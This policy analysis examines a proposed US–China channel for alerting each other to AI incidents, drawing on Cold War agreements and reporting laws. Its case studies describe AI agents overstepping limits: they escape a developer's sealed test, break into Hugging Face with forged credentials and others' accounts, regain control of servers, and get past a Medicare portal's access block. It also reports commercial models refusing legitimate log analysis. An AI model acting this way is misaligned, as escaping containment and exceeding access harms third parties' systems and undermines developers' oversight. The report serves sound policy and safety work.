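In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

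Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In a speech at the summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian magazine report from the same day, said the two governments still had to define the details of the incident channel.

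The most concrete news from Shenzhen was about human control of military operations. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Biden and Xi's narrower understanding of November 2024, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, did appear in official summaries. The new understanding also does not cover what either government must report after an accident.

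Nothing public defines the threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a brief report from a minor outlet, noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that the governments had not said what was reportable, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The statements from Shenzhen do not appear to answer these questions. Officials may have agreed on more in private, as American and Soviet officials did in 1976 on coded hotline messages that apparently stayed secret for decades.

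The experts VOA interviewed after the September summit suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. OpenAI has said that in June 2026 one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, and that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If that had happened to a Chinese service, it would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. It is unclear whether it would have been a "national security event" in Bessent's sense.

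Staffing depends on which agency will run the channel, which neither government has announced. Bessent speaks for the channel in Washington, but the Treasury is an unlikely place for a round-the-clock watch on computer intrusions. Triolo told VOA that the work would need technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutions. Before the governments could share information about serious incidents, both would also need rules requiring companies to report them.

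### How it compares with the Cold War agreements

| Question | Cold War agreements | AI incident channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is connected? | Heads of government (hotline); naval attachés and captains (Incidents at Sea Agreement); one office in each capital (Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers) | The two governments; no office named |
| Is someone always on duty? | Yes, for the hotline and the centres | Not stated |
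| Must a government send a message? | Yes, under the Accidents Measures Agreement; no, under the hotline agreement | Bessent describes alerts, but neither published text contains a duty |
| What is the threshold? | A risk of nuclear war (Accidents Measures Agreement) | The United States proposed "national security events"; no agreed definition is public |
| Does it cover events whose cause is unknown? | Yes (Accidents Measures Agreement) | Not stated |
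| Must the other side answer a question? | Yes, after three of the coded messages of 1976 | Not stated |
| Are there standard messages? | Hotline codes, naval signals and the centres' treaty formats | None published |
| Does it restrict conduct? | Yes, at sea | No |
| Do officials review how it works? | Yearly (Incidents at Sea Agreement) | Possibly in the AI dialogue; the texts mention only one further exchange |
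| Are the messages confidential? | Yes, for the centres, unless both governments decide otherwise | Not stated |
| How long does it last? | No end date for the Accidents Measures Agreement; twelve months' notice to leave the centres' agreement | Not stated |

EconoTimes paraphrases Bessent as saying that either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. If the channel covers only this, a government could use it when it knows that one of its own country's systems has gone wrong, but not when it finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its power network and doesn't know whose model it is. The 1971 agreement covered both cases, because it also required a side that saw an unidentified object to report it.

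On the published evidence, the channel most resembles the 1963 hotline, which also did not oblige either side to send anything. Unlike the hotline memorandum, however, the September texts do not settle the route, the equipment or the costs. This is not yet a sign of failure, because in September 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed only that a channel should exist. The hotline opened ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed a finished design, but the risk reduction centres took almost two years to go from a summit decision to a signed agreement.

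The politics around the channel are more worrying. A useful clarification might require technical details about a model, but Trump said after the September summit that he did not want to open up American AI to China because "we're leading by a lot", CBS News reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA.

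The officials who negotiated the AI channel were also negotiating tariffs. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Doshi had recommended that both governments keep risk reduction separate from their other disputes, but neither September text commits them to this. If the truce breaks down, either government could suspend the channel, as Beijing suspended the maritime talks in 2022.

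## How do AI incidents differ from nuclear and naval ones?

The US–China channel can carry only what the two governments know. When an American warning computer failed in 1979 or a Soviet submarine caught fire in 1986, the government that had to explain the event owned the equipment and employed the people who ran it. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, the equipment belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. No government could have fully explained either event until OpenAI found out what its AI agents had done, which took a week in one case and nearly eight weeks in the other.

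### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and the other was for internal research only. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a sealed test environment to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as unintended.

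Both companies are American, so no government had to explain anything to another. The table below is based on a hypothetical case in which Hugging Face is Chinese and each company immediately tells its own government everything it knows.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What Beijing could honestly have said | What Washington could honestly have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a server in its research network, and shuts the server down | Nothing | An American developer lost control of agents inside its own network and believes it has dealt with the problem |
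| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests; a day later agents are on the internet | Nothing | The same, though it is no longer true |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them around the end of this period | An unknown intruder is in a Chinese company's systems | Nothing about this intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account | AI agents broke in; we do not know who ran them or which model they used | We know of no American involvement |
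| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity in its network | No change | An American developer has found agents misbehaving; we know of no link to the intrusion |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a match | The evidence points to an American company's agents | American agents were probably responsible, and the developer says nobody ordered it |

OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

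For about a week, Hugging Face had a fairly good description of the intruder but did not know where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the agents might run on a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or on a freely available model without restrictions. It did not suggest the true explanation, which was that the agents had escaped from a developer's own test. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still presented the breach as part of a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. A government that read this during a dispute with a rival would have had some reason to suspect the rival.

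A request for clarification could have made things worse. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. If Beijing had asked Washington that day whether the agents were American, and Washington had asked OpenAI, the company would presumably have said no. Washington would then have passed on a false answer in good faith, as Ambassador Dobrynin did in October 1962 when he denied that there were missiles in Cuba. It would have had to retract the answer three days later.

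The companies found the connection by sharing evidence. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The exchange took a day, but both companies were American and both wanted an answer. A Chinese company might have needed permission to send the same evidence to an American one, and OpenAI's lawyers might have hesitated to reply.

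A warning on 5 July would have reached Beijing six days before the attack, but it would have concerned a fault inside one company's network, with no sign of who might be affected. It might never have left the company anyway. On 27 June, staff had traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication with each other was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. Information inside a company can fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's notice of its rocket launch did inside the Russian government in 1995.

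Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face's account agrees with it where they overlap, but Hugging Face could see only its own systems. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't confirm how the company handled the June alert or what it knew on 19 and 20 July, the dates a suspicious government would care about most.

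### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident did less damage and took much longer to come to light. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent's access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

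The dates below come mainly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

| Date (2026) | Days since entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | 54 | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing its models' past behaviour |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
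| 15 September | 89 | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| Late September | About 100 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

For the first 54 days, neither the Australian nor the US government could have said anything, because nobody had noticed the intrusion. From 11 August, the US government could have told Australia that an American company's agent had entered the portal by accident, but only if OpenAI had told the US government, and there is no public sign that OpenAI did. From 10 September, the Australian government could have reported that an American company had admitted to an intrusion, but it had not yet checked the company's explanation.

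OpenAI at first blamed the 30 days between discovery and notice on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was more apologetic before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The negotiators of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement had reached the same view when they required notice of unexplained incidents as well as accidents.

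OpenAI chose a public mailbox for a similar reason. Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A better opportunity had come about a week before the email, when Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's version of the story. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

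Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI's decision to report it anyway makes its claim that the breach was an accident easier to believe.

### How much of this is new?

The clearest difference from the Cold War cases is that private companies hold the facts about AI incidents. In 1962 the Kremlin did not know that its officers in Cuba were about to shoot down an American aircraft, but it could order them to report afterwards. Washington has no such chain of command over OpenAI. Even a cooperative company may need weeks to answer a question about its own agents. In October, Information Age reported that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) for other incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A foreign ministry could hardly repeat that search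 to check the result.

The company's interests also differ from its government's. A government that fears a war wants to explain an accident quickly, while a company may be more worried about a lawsuit. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in its response to the Hugging Face incident, and the company hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist the lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement after a breach, partly because it can help keep the experts' findings confidential in court, but it could also delay a message that a government urgently needs.

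The AI cases differ from nuclear and naval ones in how little the victim can learn about the origin. A warship flies a flag, and after Chernobyl the winds gave Swedish scientists a good idea of where the radiation had come from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through many short-lived computing environments, gave their instructions through public services and used other people's accounts. Even a trail that led to an American server would not have shown whether an intelligence agency, a criminal or a test program had used it. It is less unusual for the victim to notice first. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the contamination from Chernobyl before Moscow had said anything, and in the Medicare case the victim noticed nothing.

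Cold War events could be as hard to interpret at first as AI incidents. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 are examples. But once the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion, officers knew there had been no attack, which was what they most urgently needed to find out. An intrusion into a computer network has no comparable point at which the uncertainty ends, so the victim can wait a month and still not know whether anyone intended it.

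An AI system may also still be acting while the governments talk. The fire on K-219 lasted three days in 1986, but it did not start new fires on other ships. OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem on 6 July, and agents found another way out on 8 July. The company kept running the same kind of test for six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, then found another version of the model running on 29 July. If Washington had assured Beijing on any of these dates that the danger was over, it might have had to apologise within days.

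The agents also moved quickly, gaining far-reaching control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers within 13 hours of running their first program on one of its machines. Hugging Face later recovered a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to read it in hours, where people would have needed days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the work because the log was full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese company, on its own machines. A national response team that has not arranged for a suitable model in advance could lose its first day to similar refusals.

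Yet nobody in these cases had to decide within minutes whether to launch missiles. A message that arrived three hours after the attack on Hugging Face began would still have been very useful, but that delay would make a message about a false missile alarm useless. A channel for this kind of AI incident can probably be slower than the hotline, but it may have to carry updates for weeks as the facts change. A military drone out of control near a rival's ship would be much more like the Cold War cases.

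OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Chernobyl also affected many countries, and governments responded with a convention open to all of them. A channel between the United States and China would leave out everyone else. If one faulty agent entered networks in ten countries, the United States would have to inform every affected country except China separately, and an ally that learned of the problem after China did would probably be angry.

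Secrecy was already a problem after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, when each side held evidence it did not want to show. In the AI cases, much of the secret information belongs to a company. To explain the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to describe an unreleased model that it had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. A rival's intelligence agency would want to know what such a model can do, because the same abilities would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI also withheld the name of one service involved, calling it "Organization 1" in its report. An early warning can also be dangerous. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the affected server software about a security flaw so that the maker could fix it. If Washington had sent the same details to Beijing that day, it would have given a rival a way into every other company that used the software.

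### Would the law have told a government sooner?

A government can pass on a warning only after someone has given it one, so domestic reporting rules affect how soon an international channel can be useful. California, New York, the European Union and China have adopted such rules, with very different triggers for reporting. The table gives the rules' main terms as adopted, including the 2026 amendments to New York's law.

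| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A "critical safety incident": death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls and so shows a much higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
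| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, which under the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; under the voluntary code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025; penalties possible since August 2026 |
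| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | An incident above a set level of harm, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Since November 2025 |

The American and European reporting rules apply to the AI developer, while China's apply to whoever operates the affected network, whether the cause was an attack or a fault. The Chinese government would therefore probably hear quickly about a serious intrusion into a large Chinese network, but the operator's report might not identify the developer.

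If the two incidents of 2026 had met every trigger, and New York's law had already been in force, the reports would have been due on these dates.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 26 August |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 14 August |
| EU code, 5 days | 25 July | 16 August |
| China, 4 hours | The day the victim detected the intrusion, no later than 16 July | 10 September, if the agency read the email that day |
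| What actually happened | The victim told the police by 16 July; OpenAI told the public on 21 July | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |

A developer's reporting deadline would run from the day OpenAI discovered its agents' part in each incident, which was 20 July for Hugging Face and 11 August for Medicare. In the Hugging Face case, none of the deadlines for developers would have improved on what OpenAI did. A Chinese-style rule might have brought the victim's report forward by a few days at most, but that report would not have named the culprit. In the Medicare case, the New York deadline would have saved 27 days, the European one 25 and the Californian one 15. None of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A rule requiring the victim to report within four hours could have saved the five days that Services Australia took to inform the Signals Directorate.

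Even these savings depend on an incident meeting the triggers, and the Medicare breach probably met none of them. Nobody was hurt, and the agent saw statistics and file names. The European rules also cover models placed on the EU market, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes the model in this case as unreleased. The attack on Hugging Face is a better candidate because a commercial model took part, so it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, though the research model did most of the damage. Under California's law, OpenAI could argue that the attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

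An earlier trigger for reporting would have helped most. If the rules had required OpenAI to report its agents' takeover of an internal server, which it discovered on 5 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July and the European code's five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week too late. But on 5 July OpenAI knew of no outside victim, so the incident would have had to qualify as a model deceiving its developer. The agents had used a forged credential to gain control, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

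Another gap concerns who receives the reports. A report on the Medicare breach would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the European Union, not to the Australian government. California's emergency office may forward reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to, and there seems to be no comparable federal duty for AI developers to report directly. Even if the office did forward the report, the US government would have had to decide whether to tell Australia. Each additional office could delay the news or fail to see why it mattered to another country.

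Australia had no rule that clearly applied. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival American developer, both told the inquiry that notification was at their discretion, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 based on Reuters. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. ČT24 reports that incident reporting will become mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that officials are to consider time limits for reports and that there is no reporting duty or start date yet. The government plans to bring an AI bill to parliament in 2027.

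HeadTopics adds that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This could speed up reporting, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep checking its facts before it reports. OpenAI has already become faster without a legal duty. Kwon said the company told New South Wales within 48 hours when one of its agents got into a state government system around the end of September. By then OpenAI was watching its models in real time during tests, so it noticed the intrusion far sooner than the 54 days it had needed in the Medicare case.

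## Which features of the four agreements could carry over to AI incidents?

Once a developer has reported an incident to its own government, that government needs a procedure for telling its rival. The four Cold War agreements contain nine features it could borrow. Written messages and permanent staff would work for AI incidents almost unchanged. Most of the others would need changes, because companies have the facts about an incident and an AI agent can act for weeks without revealing whose it is. Advance notice of AI training would do little to prevent misattribution.

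### Four designs that borrow from the Cold War

The oldest design deals with military machines. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress, suggested that the United States, Russia and China work on an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives the idea only a sentence. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed it in detail in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They wanted rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces. A foreign navy could check compliance with such rules by watching whether a drone keeps its distance, even though it cannot inspect the drone's software.

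Horowitz and Scharre looked for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, if every navy announced that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, shooting at one would start a fight. They also describe how such rules can collapse. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the established rules for attacking ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

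Their design would fill a gap. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian fighter that struck an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But rules for visible machines would not have helped with the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Ruhl's proposal builds on the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement and includes civilian AI. The two governments may not need a new hotline, since they could agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. He also suggests that they tell each other about major training runs and new military AI systems. His domestic precedent was a requirement that American companies tell their own government about large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ruhl does not propose a threshold for reporting.

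The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published two more designs in 2026. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for urgent technical facts. Its three tiers set when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. The scheme draws on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. As NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains, information sharing is a continuous exchange that helps people learn and prevent accidents, incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority about a particular event, and incident response is the work of dealing with that event.

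Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes the other IAPS design, a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. Its structure is adapted from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Beijing suspended meetings under that agreement in 2022, and they resumed twenty months later. The agreement is better evidence that such talks can resume after a dispute than that they prevent accidents. The two IAPS designs complement each other, because officials who have to send an urgent notice need definitions that both sides have already agreed on.

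### Feature by feature

| Feature | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | Usable | Technical staff need exact addresses, times and file names, and a record they can correct |
| Duty to report unexplained incidents | Usable with changes | It suits events that only one side has noticed, but it needs a threshold other than the risk of nuclear war |
| Duty to contain | Usable with changes | A developer can stop agents it runs, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded |
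| Right to ask for clarification | Usable with changes | A government has to ask companies before it can answer |
| Advance notice | Unsuitable for AI training; usable with changes for military drones | Nobody mistakes a training run for an attack, but a drone exercise can look like one |
| Agreed signals | Usable with changes | Drones can display them, but an escaped agent may drop its identifier |
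| Daily routine traffic | Usable with changes | No treaty yet produces regular notices about AI |
| Permanent staff | Usable | Agents work at night and at weekends |
| Private annual review | Usable with changes | A year is too long, and companies would have to take part |

The 1971 agreement required whichever side noticed an event to report it, and an AI version should keep this duty. Deciding which events must be reported is harder. Elmgren and Koh would cover events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. This threshold would exclude the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and the agents' takeover of a server inside OpenAI on 5 July 2026, even though the takeover came six days before the attack on Hugging Face.

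The framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* treats a near miss as grounds for an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share. To avoid sending each other too many urgent alerts, governments could report near misses in a weekly bulletin and reserve the urgent channel for threats to life or essential services, and for agents still active in someone else's network.

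The duty to contain should come with a duty to keep evidence, because a developer that hurriedly wipes its servers may destroy the proof that it had an accident. The victim's government should also decide what containment happens inside its country's networks. An American company might be able to send a stop command to its agent inside a Chinese server, but doing so without permission would be a second intrusion. Rivals could also share methods of containment. According to NSCAI, in the 1970s the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology that prevents the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons. The commission was unsure whether AI has an equivalent that would make systems safer without also making them much stronger.

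A government that asks for clarification should get a first answer within hours, even if the answer is that nobody knows yet. The answer should also describe the search behind it. If Washington had passed on OpenAI's likely denial in July 2026 as "the agents are not American", it would soon have had to retract that statement. An answer such as "Four of the six developers we asked have searched their logs and found no match" would have remained true.

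Ruhl's proposal for advance notice of training runs would be easy to define. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations. Such notices might help governments follow each other's progress, but they would do little to explain an incident. Unlike a missile launch, which appears on a rival's radar within minutes, a training run happens inside a data centre. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions also began in tests of models that already existed. A navy could announce a drone exercise area a few days ahead, much as the 1972 agreement requires for other hazards.

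Drones could also carry agreed signals, such as lights, paint or radio broadcasts. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart recommends a signal that an uncrewed vessel's operator has lost control of it. Ships already display two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre. Other navies can check a drone's lights, position and course, but Shugart warns that they cannot readily check whether it is acting autonomously. A navy could therefore show the loss-of-control signal to excuse a deliberate approach. The signals may still be worth having. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a wargame concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such safety rules even if China refused or cheated.

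An AI agent on the internet would need a digital identifier instead. Its developer could sign each of the agent's requests with a secret key, and anyone who received a request could check the signature against a public list. Nobody without the key could forge a valid signature. This would help a hospital find the right company quickly if an agent malfunctioned but otherwise worked normally. But an agent that has escaped can leave the signature off, and the Hugging Face intruders used other people's accounts. Investigators would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing identifier.

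Routine traffic needs a subject that both governments want to discuss, and a small poll suggests that software flaws could be one. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Staff could exchange weekly notices about software flaws, but only those already fixed, because an unfixed flaw could be used in an attack. This would give the two offices practice with real technical messages.

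The staff would need to include people who can read computer logs. They would also need a telephone number for someone at each large developer who can stop an agent at any hour. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in a workshop of AI companies and scholars compared such a body to the computer emergency teams that many countries already have.

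The officers at the annual naval reviews commanded the ships, but AI officials cannot change how a private company runs its tests unless the company attends the review or the law lets them give it orders. Godek and Elmgren include industry representatives in their dialogue. The companies would want to protect trade secrets, and Shoker and colleagues list methods other industries use to do this, such as removing names from reports or giving the reports to a trusted third party. A review every three months would suit the pace of AI better than a yearly one.

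### What the designers disagree about

The main argument for a civilian host is that Beijing has often cut military contacts. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. But Beijing also suspended climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, so contact through a civilian office could also be suspended for political reasons. In an incident such as a drone heading for a ship, the drone's operators would also know more about it than a diplomat would.

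Godek and Elmgren would leave physical encounters involving military AI to the existing defence channels. For other AI incidents, Elmgren and Koh point to the American risk reduction centre, which has a State Department director and a senior military officer as deputy. The host's staff will also need authority over other agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders may otherwise end up with "a channel rather than a process".

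China's suspicion of American proposals is a good reason to keep the arrangement voluntary. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". At the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Joining a voluntary channel commits each side to little, so neither can demand much in return.

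A political promise with precise triggers would probably produce more notices than a treaty with vague ones. The 1971 duty was binding, but no notice of a false missile alarm has come to light. New START, which named the exact movements to report, produced a steady flow of notices. The best argument for a binding duty is still that governments keep quiet about embarrassing events when they are free to. Domestic experience also favours combining voluntary and mandatory reporting. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* finds that each has limitations when a country uses it alone.

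Technical staff can compare logs, and they have less reason than presidents to worry about losing face. They can also start work before their leaders have agreed on a position, if their instructions allow it. But only a leader can hold back retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Both groups can be involved early if technical staff send the first notice without waiting for approval and inform their leaders at the same time.

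A bilateral channel leaves out most possible victims of an AI incident. Shugart adds that China prefers multilateral arrangements for verification. Elmgren and Koh start with two states because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and because fewer parties have fewer competing aims. A global body would also face the disagreement between Washington and Beijing over the UN's role in AI, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes. Starting with two states seems right, provided that they publish the notification form so that Washington can send Australia the same facts it sends China.

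The hardest dispute is about blame. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry technical facts without attribution, and would handle attacks attributed to a state elsewhere. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, similarly suggests organising the new dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. A 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi is a good precedent for this caution. They agreed not to steal trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. According to Kimmel, the agreement was unenforceable and did not last, and neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

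A government whose hospitals have stopped working wants to know above all who did it. Nobody can sort incidents into accidents and attacks before sending the first message, because the cause is still unknown. The channel could carry facts that help identify the source, such as which company's agent it was and what instructions it had, without requiring the two offices to agree on whether it was an attack. If the evidence later pointed to an attack, the governments could argue about that elsewhere and keep the technical exchange open until the agent had stopped.

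### An invented case: hospitals in Sichuan

Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it and takes over hospital computers in Sichuan to gain processing power. The hospitals' systems begin to fail at 9 a.m. on Monday in Beijing, 9 p.m. on Sunday in Washington. In both versions below, the company notices six hours later, but it has to tell the government immediately only in the second.

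| Hours after the first failure | Leaders' hotline alone | Reporting duty, staffed centres and shared logs | Where the procedure could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Nine hospitals lose access to patient records and postpone operations; Chinese investigators trace the intruder to rented servers in Virginia | The same | The agent deletes the hospitals' logs |
| 6–8 | The company stops the copies it can find and calls its lawyers | The company also calls the American centre at hour 7; the centre notifies Beijing at hour 8 | The company notices too late, or its lawyers delay the call |
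| 9–12 | Chinese leaders discuss whether the United States has attacked them | The Chinese centre confirms receipt and has the hospitals block the agent's servers; Washington reports another copy running in a third country | The Chinese duty officer waits for political approval |
| 26 | The presidents speak; the American has asked only his own agencies and denies any involvement | The presidents speak with the same written facts in front of them | A president claims more than the facts support |
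| 30–48 | Beijing publicly accuses Washington and cancels trade talks | The centres compare logs, which match except for a gap of 40 minutes | The company withholds its log, or the hospitals refuse to share theirs |
| 60–72 | The company tells Washington, and the president withdraws his denial | The company looks for the missing records; the leaders argue about compensation | Beijing takes the gap as proof of a cover-up |

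With only a hotline, the president's denial at hour 26 is honest but misleading, and a bare denial does little to reduce suspicion anyway. When he corrects it forty hours later, his government appears to be changing its story under pressure, as Moscow did in 1983. A careful president could have avoided this by calling the large developers before he spoke, but a hotline would not have prompted him to.

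In the second version, the American centre could send this first notification at hour 8:

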